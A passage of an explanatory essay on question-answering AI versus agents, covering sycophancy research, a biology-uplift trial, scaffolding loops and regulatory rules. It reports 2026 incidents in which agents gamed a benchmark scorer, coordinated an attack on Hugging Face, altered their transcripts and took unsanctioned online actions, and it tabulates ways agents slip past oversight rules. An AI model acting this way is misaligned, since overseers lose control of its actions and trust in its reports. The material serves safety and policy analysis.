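Chatbots also influence people by agreeing with them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied what they call social sycophancy, in which a model affirms a user's actions or self-image. A model can do this even while contradicting the user. For example, if someone writes that they think they did something wrong, the model might reply that they did what was right for them.

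Cheng and colleagues measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. They gave the models 11,587 questions and statements and used another language model, which they had checked against human judges, to label the replies. On ordinary requests for advice, they report that the models endorsed the user's actions 48 per cent more often than people did. They also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had voted against all of these posters, but the models sided with them 51 per cent of the time on average. The Decoder describes one case in which a person had hung rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. Reddit's top answer explained that visitors are meant to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and called the lack of bins unfortunate.

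Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people to find out how such replies affect them. In the most realistic one, 800 participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight rounds with either a flattering model or a critical one. Those who talked to the flattering model rated themselves about 25 per cent more "in the right" and were about 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, where people read a single reply about an imagined conflict. Telling these participants that an AI had written the reply made them trust it less but didn't reduce its effect on their judgement.

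These figures compare flattery with criticism, since the experiments had no neutral condition. Cheng and colleagues had found that people often took neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from the critical model making people more willing to apologise than they would have been without it.

Participants rated the flattering replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality and were 13 per cent more likely to say they would come back with similar questions. Many described the flattering model as "objective" or "fair".

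This preference could turn into influence that nobody planned. Suppose, with invented numbers, that raters compare pairs of replies and pick the flattering one 55 per cent of the time. A network trained on these choices to score replies would typically score the flattering reply higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. If the pretrained model flatters 30 per cent of the time and developers train it perfectly on these scores, with a KL penalty of strength 0.1, the finished model flatters 76 per cent of the time, even though the raters only slightly preferred flattery.

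The users of this model become surer that they are right, though its training rewarded only replies that raters liked. If the company then keeps whichever version brings the most users back, it selects for flattery again. Cheng and colleagues think training for user satisfaction has probably already shifted models toward flattery, though they did not trace the flattery they measured to its source in training.

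Flattery has no overall direction, because it supports whatever the person asking already believes. If two neighbours quarrel over a fence and each asks the same chatbot who is right, it may well encourage them both. This makes the quarrel worse without advancing any goal the chatbot could have. A system that was steering people would have to favour one result.

Flattery also seems fairly easy to reduce. The team found that telling a model to begin its reply with "wait a minute" makes it more critical (Stanford University, 2026). Since such a small instruction reduces the flattery, the model doesn't seem to be protecting it as an aim. But training on approval could also produce a system that works out what will please each reader, and that system might behave the same way until somebody tried to change it.

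### Readers with harmful aims

A reader who already intends harm needs correct answers rather than persuasion, so an honest and accurate oracle is more useful to them than a deceptive one.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of how much language models help beginners with laboratory skills that could be misused. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked alone on tasks that model how a laboratory produces a virus. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. Of the 77 people with models, 4 completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent).

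So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without models and 40 per cent with them. At the 6.6 per cent rate they saw, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the rate to about 12 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with models seriously hindering beginners and with models more than doubling their chances of success.

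Other measurements in the trial suggest a modest benefit. People with models did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. After seeing the low completion rates, the researchers added an analysis that pooled all the tasks. It estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

The trial is good evidence that a chatbot of mid-2025 could not turn most beginners into competent virologists within two months, but it is poor evidence about later models. Anthropic's newest model in the trial was Claude Opus 4.1, and by the following spring Hackenburg and colleagues were using Opus 4.6. Some of the participants' difficulties arose because the models often got details wrong in one of the tasks, and a more accurate system would remove that obstacle. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result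 as an estimate of the worst case. They also did not test experts, who can judge which answers to trust.

But a better oracle might not remove every obstacle. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single model, probably because handling cells is easier to learn by watching than by reading. Models helped beginners far more with biology tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to models raised their accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. Answers seem to help people more with reasoning than with manual work. This would also hinder an oracle with an aim of its own, because it would depend on people to do the manual work.

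### An honest oracle with one owner

An oracle can set people against each other even if nobody asks it for anything dangerous. Suppose two countries are negotiating over the water from a shared river and would normally split it about evenly. One of them owns an honest oracle and asks it what smallest share the other would accept. The oracle correctly answers 20 per cent. The owner offers 21 per cent and refuses to move, and the other country ends up with less than half of what it would otherwise have received. If that country finds out why, it has a reason to steal or sabotage the oracle, and the owner has a reason to prepare for that.

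This could become a very serious conflict, but the oracle takes no side in it and would have answered the other country just as honestly. Boxing the oracle, limiting its goal to one question or training it without a stake in outcomes would not help, because these measures only prevent it from working against its owner. They make it a more dependable tool for whoever owns it, which is why Bostrom counted the owner's advantage against oracles.

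Hackenburg and colleagues describe two ways in which persuasive AI could concentrate power. The richest campaigns and governments might get the most capable systems. Or everyone might have equal access, and the companies that supply the systems would gain influence by deciding which positions their models argue for. The owner of a widely used oracle could do something similar by deliberately slanting its answers. A slant as slight as the one in GPT-4o's summaries could decide a close vote, and few readers would notice it. Suppose 495,000 of a million voters favour a proposal. If 100,000 voters consult the oracle and its answers persuade 6,000 opponents to switch sides, the proposal passes with 501,000 votes.

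Wider access would weaken the owner's advantage. If both countries could consult the oracle about the river, each would know the other's limit and neither would gain much. Hackenburg and colleagues also think cheap persuasive AI could help small charities compete with richer rivals. But wider access also brings in more people with harmful aims. Researchers quoted in LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views new study finds* warn that even groups with little computing power could train highly persuasive models without the safeguards that large developers add. An oracle's owner could let everyone ask questions but withhold the most dangerous answers, as LawZero's scaffold is meant to do, though someone would have to decide which answers to withhold.

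### What the reader supplies

A reader who follows an AI system's advice gives it the means to act, which is the fourth of the five conditions for a conflict between an AI system and people. The persuasion experiments suggest that these means are considerable, at least for decisions that require little of the reader. A reader who runs a ministry or a laboratory also supplies part of the fifth condition, enough ability to prevail, because the system can then draw on that reader's staff, money and authority. The beginners in the biology trial would have added much less to the system's ability.

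Readers cannot supply the first three conditions, which concern how the system chooses its answers and what it aims at. Readers may have aims that reach decades ahead and that other people oppose, but using an oracle to pursue those aims is misuse.

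## How question-answering systems are turned into agents, and why

A short program can carry out an oracle's answer in place of a person, then send the oracle a description of the result and a request for the next step. Developers build most of today's AI agents this way, with a language model as the oracle.

Tallinn raised this possibility in 2011, long before such models existed. In his published emails with Karnofsky, he called a passive oracle inherently unstable, because anyone could connect a trivial "master" program to it. His example was a program that repeatedly asks the oracle which packets of data to send over the internet to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere. When Tallinn asked whether it would be trivial to turn Karnofsky's tool into an agent with such a loop, Karnofsky answered, "Probably though not definitely," but doubted that a program that can only send data would achieve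 as much as a well-funded person with a body.

Karnofsky also thought few people would want to turn a question-answering system into an agent. He wrote that Google Maps doesn't drive a car unless somebody connects the car to it, which he considered neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person. Companies have since invested heavily in self-driving cars.

### A loop around a model

In outline, a scaffold looks like this:

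```
history = request
while not finished(history):
    command = model(history)
    result = run(command)
    history = history + command + result
```

Suppose a doctor asks for the average recovery time in a folder of trial records. At first the history contains only her request, and the model writes a command that lists the files. The scaffold runs the command and adds the list to the history. The model reads the request and the list, then writes a command that averages one column. This command fails because some entries are blank. The scaffold adds the error message to the history, so the model next writes a command that skips the blanks, which returns 14 days. The model then writes its answer, and the loop ends.

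Without the scaffold, a chatbot would have given the doctor instructions for doing all this herself. She could have done the scaffold's job by hand, running each command and pasting the result back. That would have taken longer, but she would have seen every command before it ran.

Besides means to act, the loop can supply two of the other conditions for a conflict. First, the system selects what it does by the results, because the loop continues until something works, even though each command may be only the model's best guess at what a competent programmer would type next. If one attempt succeeds 30 per cent of the time and the failures are independent, at least one of five attempts succeeds 83 per cent of the time. Second, the system can keep the same aim for days, even if the model has no memory of its own, because the history carries the request from each pass to the next.

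Designs for passive systems are limited in what they can achieve by themselves, because a short-horizon oracle can still be used to pursue a distant goal. If a loop repeatedly queries the oracle for the best next step toward that goal, the combined system pursues it.

Shunyu Yao and colleagues described an early version of the loop in *ReAct* (2022). Their model alternated between writing out its reasoning and taking actions such as searching Wikipedia. One purpose was to answer questions better, since a model that can check a fact is less likely to invent it. AutoGPT, a free program released in 2023, used OpenAI's models to divide a user's goal into tasks and work through them. It attracted a lot of interest but often got stuck repeating itself.

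Current agents work much better, partly because developers now train models inside the loop as well as adding a loop to a finished model. They use reinforcement learning to reward a long series of commands that completes a task. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, contrasts the first chatbots, which responded and stopped, with successors that browse the web, run code and carry out complex projects. With this training, some of the persistence that once came only from the scaffold can end up in the model's weights.

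### When the best answer is a program

Somebody who never builds such a loop might still receive one as an answer. *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (Veedrac, 2022) tells a story about a text predictor whose builder has good reason to consider it passive. It has no wishes or memory, and a single pass allows about as much thinking as a person does in ten seconds. The builder asks for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. When the builder asks for a better way, the model prints a short program that would prompt the same model for a list of ideas, prompt it again for code to carry out each one, and run all the code.

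This program is a small agent whose goal is to get paperclips. The model printed it because it had learned that language models can write working code, and because trying many ideas at once is a good way to get paperclips. It wasn't trying to escape or become an agent. Veedrac therefore attributes the danger to "optimality", meaning how good the answers are. Agents are effective at almost any task, so a system that gives very good answers will sometimes recommend using one.

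In the story, the builder reads the program and decides not to run it. Veedrac also describes what could have happened if the builder had run it. The code might have crashed or placed a dozen unwanted orders. In the most dramatic version, some of the programs start keeping records, coordinate with each other, and grow into a system that improves itself, although the model inside is no smarter than before. That version is speculative because it requires a long series of programs to work with nobody correcting them. AutoGPT's failures a year later suggest that the models of the time could not have done it, but those failures are weak evidence about newer models.

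Forbidding this kind of answer is also hard. When the user tells Veedrac's model not to call itself, the model recommends using a different model. When the user asks only for advice on running a paperclip factory, the model helps invent self-replicating machines, which anyone could turn into weapons by sending them new instructions.

*Tools want to become agents* makes a similar argument about planning programs. The best plan uses the owner's resources as effectively as possible, and the AI is one of those resources. Suppose Karnofsky's tool compares two ways of running a treatment programme. Of 100 patients, 70 recover if doctors run it, and 75 recover if the AI runs it and adjusts doses day and night. The tool reports the plan that puts the AI in charge because more patients recover under it.

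Both arguments apply only to questions open-ended enough that an agent could be an answer. Even a superhuman system would answer a question about the melting point of tin with a number. Programmers can also restrict a planner to a list of treatments that doctors carry out, but they would then lose the five extra recoveries.

A commenter on *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* objected that agency and the power to optimise are clearly not independent under any reasonable definition. If so, a model capable enough to be dangerous in this way may need some agency of its own, and the passive model in the story may be impossible to build.

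Veedrac grants that refusing to run the program was easy only because the model wasn't trying to get it run. An agent with that aim would have tried to persuade the reader. This is an advantage of a passive system, but it doesn't help a reader who doesn't realize what the program does.

### What agents did in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI tested several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, on a benchmark that measures how well agents can exploit flaws in software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. An error in the benchmark made some of their tasks impossible.

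METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that roughly 1,200 agents then discovered a way to communicate and sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They seem to have joined mainly to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked, so that they could get it to pass them on the impossible tasks. They did this even though they recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment.

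The agents also divided up the work. One of them coordinated several projects and, during its active periods, sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the message board. Levine points out that the goal of hacking the site came from another AI agent, not a human. Some agents took part in experiments that put their own tasks at risk to gain information for the group. A system that cared only about its score on its own task would have no obvious reason to do that. The agents might have been pursuing a shared aim or imitating how people behave in a team, and their behaviour alone doesn't show which.

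Much of this was elaborate cheating on a test, but one part comes closer to a conflict with people. The agents researched how to alter or delete the records of what they had done, and METR found small alterations in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. They did this because they expected the scorer to read the transcripts, although as far as METR knows, OpenAI had never set up that check. A record falsified to fool a scorer also misleads people who read it later.

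If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, no more than about 6 per cent of the agents used the message board. The others might also have joined the attack if they had used it, since by the afternoon of 11 July the vast majority of the agents then using the board were taking part. The LessWrong version of METR's report includes the reasoning of one agent that judged the attack malicious and stayed out of it.

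METR's figures are approximate. The investigators, who included a researcher from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note otherwise.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a smaller incident in the same month. It ran agents on a cyber security challenge 122 times, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol, which was running without its misuse filters.

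According to Scientific American, the agents contacted real people with malicious files and left behind accounts that later agents could use. One agent tried to get its code into a software project, but the project's maintainer rejected it. AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed, but called this the clearest example it had seen of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without being specifically instructed to.

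AISI had deliberately given these agents internet access, so they did not break out of anything. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (2026) adds that neither model is on sale in the configuration AISI tested, and that AISI asked people to interpret the incident with caution. Both incidents also arose in tests where the models' task was to find and exploit weaknesses, so they are poor evidence of how often an agent would do something similar during an everyday task such as booking a flight.

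### The same models without tools

Without tools, none of these models could have attacked Hugging Face or sent anyone a file. A chatbot given an impossible task can say it's impossible or pretend to have solved it, but it can't discover that a thousand copies of itself are stuck on similar tasks. If it recommends breaking into a company's systems, a person has to decide whether to do it.

Communication between copies also affects how much the system can achieve. METR found that the agents together reached milestones they could not have reached alone, because each could use what the others had learned. Communication therefore increased their ability to prevail (condition 5) without any change to the models. Conversations with a chatbot normally stay separate unless developers or users connect them.

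Removing the tools might not remove whatever led the agents to misbehave. They may have misbehaved mainly because they had days to work on a task they couldn't finish and other agents were suggesting ways to cheat. A model that only answers questions would rarely be in that situation. But reinforcement learning may have taught the models to get a passing score by any available means. A model would still have that habit when it worked as a chatbot, and could write an answer that satisfies an automatic checker or a hurried reader without being correct.

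The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to find out whether such misbehaviour can be traced to particular training runs. Researchers could also give the same models impossible problems with no tools, tell them in half the cases that an automatic scorer will grade the answer, and count how often they falsely claim success. If they did so more often when told about the scorer, they would be choosing answers for their effect on the score even when they could only answer.

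### Why developers build agents anyway

Developers could avoid many of these problems by not giving models tools. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (Gwern, 2016) gives two reasons to expect that developers will provide them anyway: agents are faster and cheaper to use, and they should also be more intelligent.

The argument about speed uses Amdahl's law, under which the slowest part of a process limits the gain from speeding up the rest. Suppose a job requires 200 commands, each of which takes the model 3 seconds to write and a person 30 seconds to read and approve. The job takes 110 minutes with the person and 10 without. A model twice as fast cuts these times to 105 and 5 minutes. As the model gets faster, waiting for approval takes up a larger share of the total time.

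Tallinn had made a similar point to Karnofsky, suggesting that rival groups would want to minimise the time their systems spent waiting for people. Karnofsky agreed that this pressure would exist but didn't think it mattered much, because he expected the first reckless owner of a powerful tool to win before any such race developed.

People may also contribute less as the machines improve. Gwern's example is advanced chess, in which people compete with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the players mostly picked among moves that several programs suggested. By about 2007, human mistakes decided more and more games, including clicks on the wrong square. An overseer who adds delay and mistakes but catches few errors is hard to justify to a company losing customers to a faster rival.

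The speed argument is weaker where the actions are slow. If each step is a laboratory test that takes a day, waiting 30 seconds for human approval adds about 0.03 per cent to the time. Many of the actions that people would most want to check, such as starting a medical trial or building a factory, are slow. High-speed trading and defence against cyber attacks are fast, so competitive pressure to remove human approval will be strongest there.

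Gwern also argues that agents are more intelligent, because a system learns and reasons better if it can choose which data to study and how long to think about each problem. Suppose a laboratory has 1,023 dilutions of an antibiotic, arranged by strength, and wants to find the weakest one that works. A program that always requests a test in the middle of the remaining range needs 10 tests, while one that receives the results in random order needs about 680 on average.

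AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, first learned to predict the moves in a collection of human games. Gwern notes that it reached professional level this way and became superhuman only after it played against itself, which let it explore positions that no human game contained. He also offers a proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An agent can always choose only to answer, so it can match the tool where actions don't help and beat it where they do. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when actions help.

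These examples show that a question-answering system benefits from making choices, but many of the choices are harmless. AlphaGo played its games on a simulated board. A program that chooses which part of an image to examine doesn't gain the ability to send an email by doing so. In the laboratory example, the program could print the name of the next dilution and a technician could run the test, which would keep nearly all of the advantage. The argument is stronger when a system must gather new information from the world quickly and repeatedly.

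The proof also compares the best possible systems rather than the ones developers can train. Language models acquired most of their general knowledge by predicting fixed text that they did not choose. Tools and reinforcement learning have since improved them a great deal, so developers seem to get the best results by combining text prediction with these methods. This supports Gwern's prediction about what developers would build more than his claim that agency is what makes a system intelligent.

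### Whether tools could compete

The engineer Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that superhuman ability could come from a large collection of AI services, each with a limited task, instead of from a single agent. In the search for a cure, one service might review the medical literature, another design compounds and a third predict their side effects. Gwern summarises Drexler's view as the claim that narrow tools will outcompete agents economically, despite the advantages of agency.

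Some of Drexler's services are more than oracles, because a service can act within its own task, for example by running a laboratory robot. He thought it unnecessary to build a single system that pursues an open-ended goal across every field. The products of 2026 only partly fit either prediction. One general model does the work of many services, contrary to Drexler's expectation, but people mostly use it for limited jobs that come to an end.

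A collection of services offers an alternative to building a dangerous agent, but it doesn't prevent anyone from building one. Even if the services are good enough for most customers, somebody can assemble them into an agent. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes Drexler as later saying that he takes the importance of concerns about agents for granted.

Steven Byrnes (2019), in *In defense of Oracle ("Tool") AI research*, accepts that agents will have a competitive advantage but denies that this is a reason to give up on oracles. He assumes for the sake of argument that researchers can make an oracle safe. He argues that every safe design will have a more powerful and less safe rival. A cautious agent, for instance, will achieve less than an unrestrained one. People will therefore have to agree at some point not to build the most powerful system they can, and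 he suggests doing so at the oracle stage. By then they would already have most of the benefits, including the oracle's advice on how to design a safe agent.

Byrnes also thought that oracles would make such an agreement easier to keep. A rogue employee could turn a restrained agent into an unrestrained one just by deleting the code that makes it ask permission, whereas turning an oracle into an agent should take more work. He was unsure how much more, because that would depend on how people built the oracle and controlled access to it. A few lines of scaffolding code have turned out to be enough to make a language model into a crude agent. Byrnes had low confidence in the post when he wrote it, and in 2022 he added a note saying that it contained errors and no longer reflected his thinking.

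His argument that people must agree on a limit somewhere is stronger than his argument about the technical barrier, because it doesn't depend on how easily one can convert an oracle into an agent. But if the conversion is easy, people would have to enforce the agreement against everyone with access to the oracle, not just the few organisations able to build one.

Karnofsky answered worries about a race by arguing that a theory of safe agents wouldn't help much. Somebody who releases an agent in the hope of gaining power is already ignoring ordinary caution, so Karnofsky saw no reason to expect that person to use such a theory. On this view, a race calls for measures against reckless builders. That is sensible, but the builders of today's agents are mostly large companies with safety teams and paying customers. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's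 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a plainer reason for building agents, which is that they make business sense and users want them. Measures aimed only at reckless people wouldn't reduce that demand.

### Rules that favour tools

*LLMs as a planning overhang*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises a difficulty with the obvious policy of restricting agents and encouraging models that only answer questions. If researchers will build agents whatever happens, each improvement in question-answering models makes the first influential agents more dangerous, because those agents can use the models as planners. The post suggests that it might therefore be better to speed up work on agents and slow down work on planners, so that agents arrive while the planners are still weak. This advice made most sense when there was a long gap between a new model and its use in agents. Developers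 now often offer a model with tools from the start, so little of that gap remains.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, proposed a different dividing line in his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He would reserve the strictest controls for systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, and would encourage powerful tools that lack at least one of these. A highly intelligent but passive oracle and a self-driving car would both fall outside the strictest category. The proposal resembles the argument for breaking a conflict into conditions, since the aim is to remove one element and keep the others.

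Levine reports that by September 2026 a bill to ban superintelligence was before the UK House of Commons and that members of the US Congress had announced another. Taken literally, such a ban would apply to an oracle as well as to an agent. Lawmakers would not have to define autonomy, but they would still need a test for superintelligence, and people would lose the oracle's benefits.

Byrnes proposed a rule that is unusually easy to state, under which a very capable AI may do nothing except "output pixels onto a screen". He hoped that outside auditors could check it. A scaffold shows what the rule leaves out. The model in a scaffold also does nothing except output text, and a separate program carries the text out. Other possible rules have similar gaps:

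| Rule | What an inspector could check | How an agent could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| The model may only display text | Whether its computer has any other output | Another program reads the text and acts on it |
| A person approves each command | The record of approvals | The person approves commands without reading them |
| The system may look things up but not change anything | The list of tools | A request for information can itself carry a message to somebody outside |
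| The system must stop after a set number of steps | The number of steps | One step starts a program that keeps running |

Another objection to Byrnes's rule, raised by a commenter on his post, is that people can technically remain in the loop without making much difference in practice. Requiring a person to approve each command has the same weakness. If she reviews 200 commands a day and one in 10,000 is harmful, she will see a harmful one about every 50 days, after approving nearly 10,000 harmless ones. Asking for her approval only when a command spends money, contacts a stranger or can't be undone would give her fewer decisions and more reason to think about each, but somebody would have to write a program that reliably recognises those commands.

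A workable rule would have to cover the model together with whatever reads its output. Such a rule would move much of the responsibility from the few companies that train the most capable models to the many people who use them. A company that runs its own model can watch for automated requests and refuse them. It can't do this once it has published the weights, because anyone with suitable computers can then run the model and add a loop.

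Regulators could instead check whether a developer has used reinforcement learning to reward a model for completing long tasks with tools. Fewer organisations do this kind of training, and it leaves records that an inspector could examine. A rule based on training would miss a passive model that somebody later wraps in a scaffold, as AutoGPT's developers did. But it would make the most persistent agents harder to build, and it would apply before anyone had connected the model to anything.
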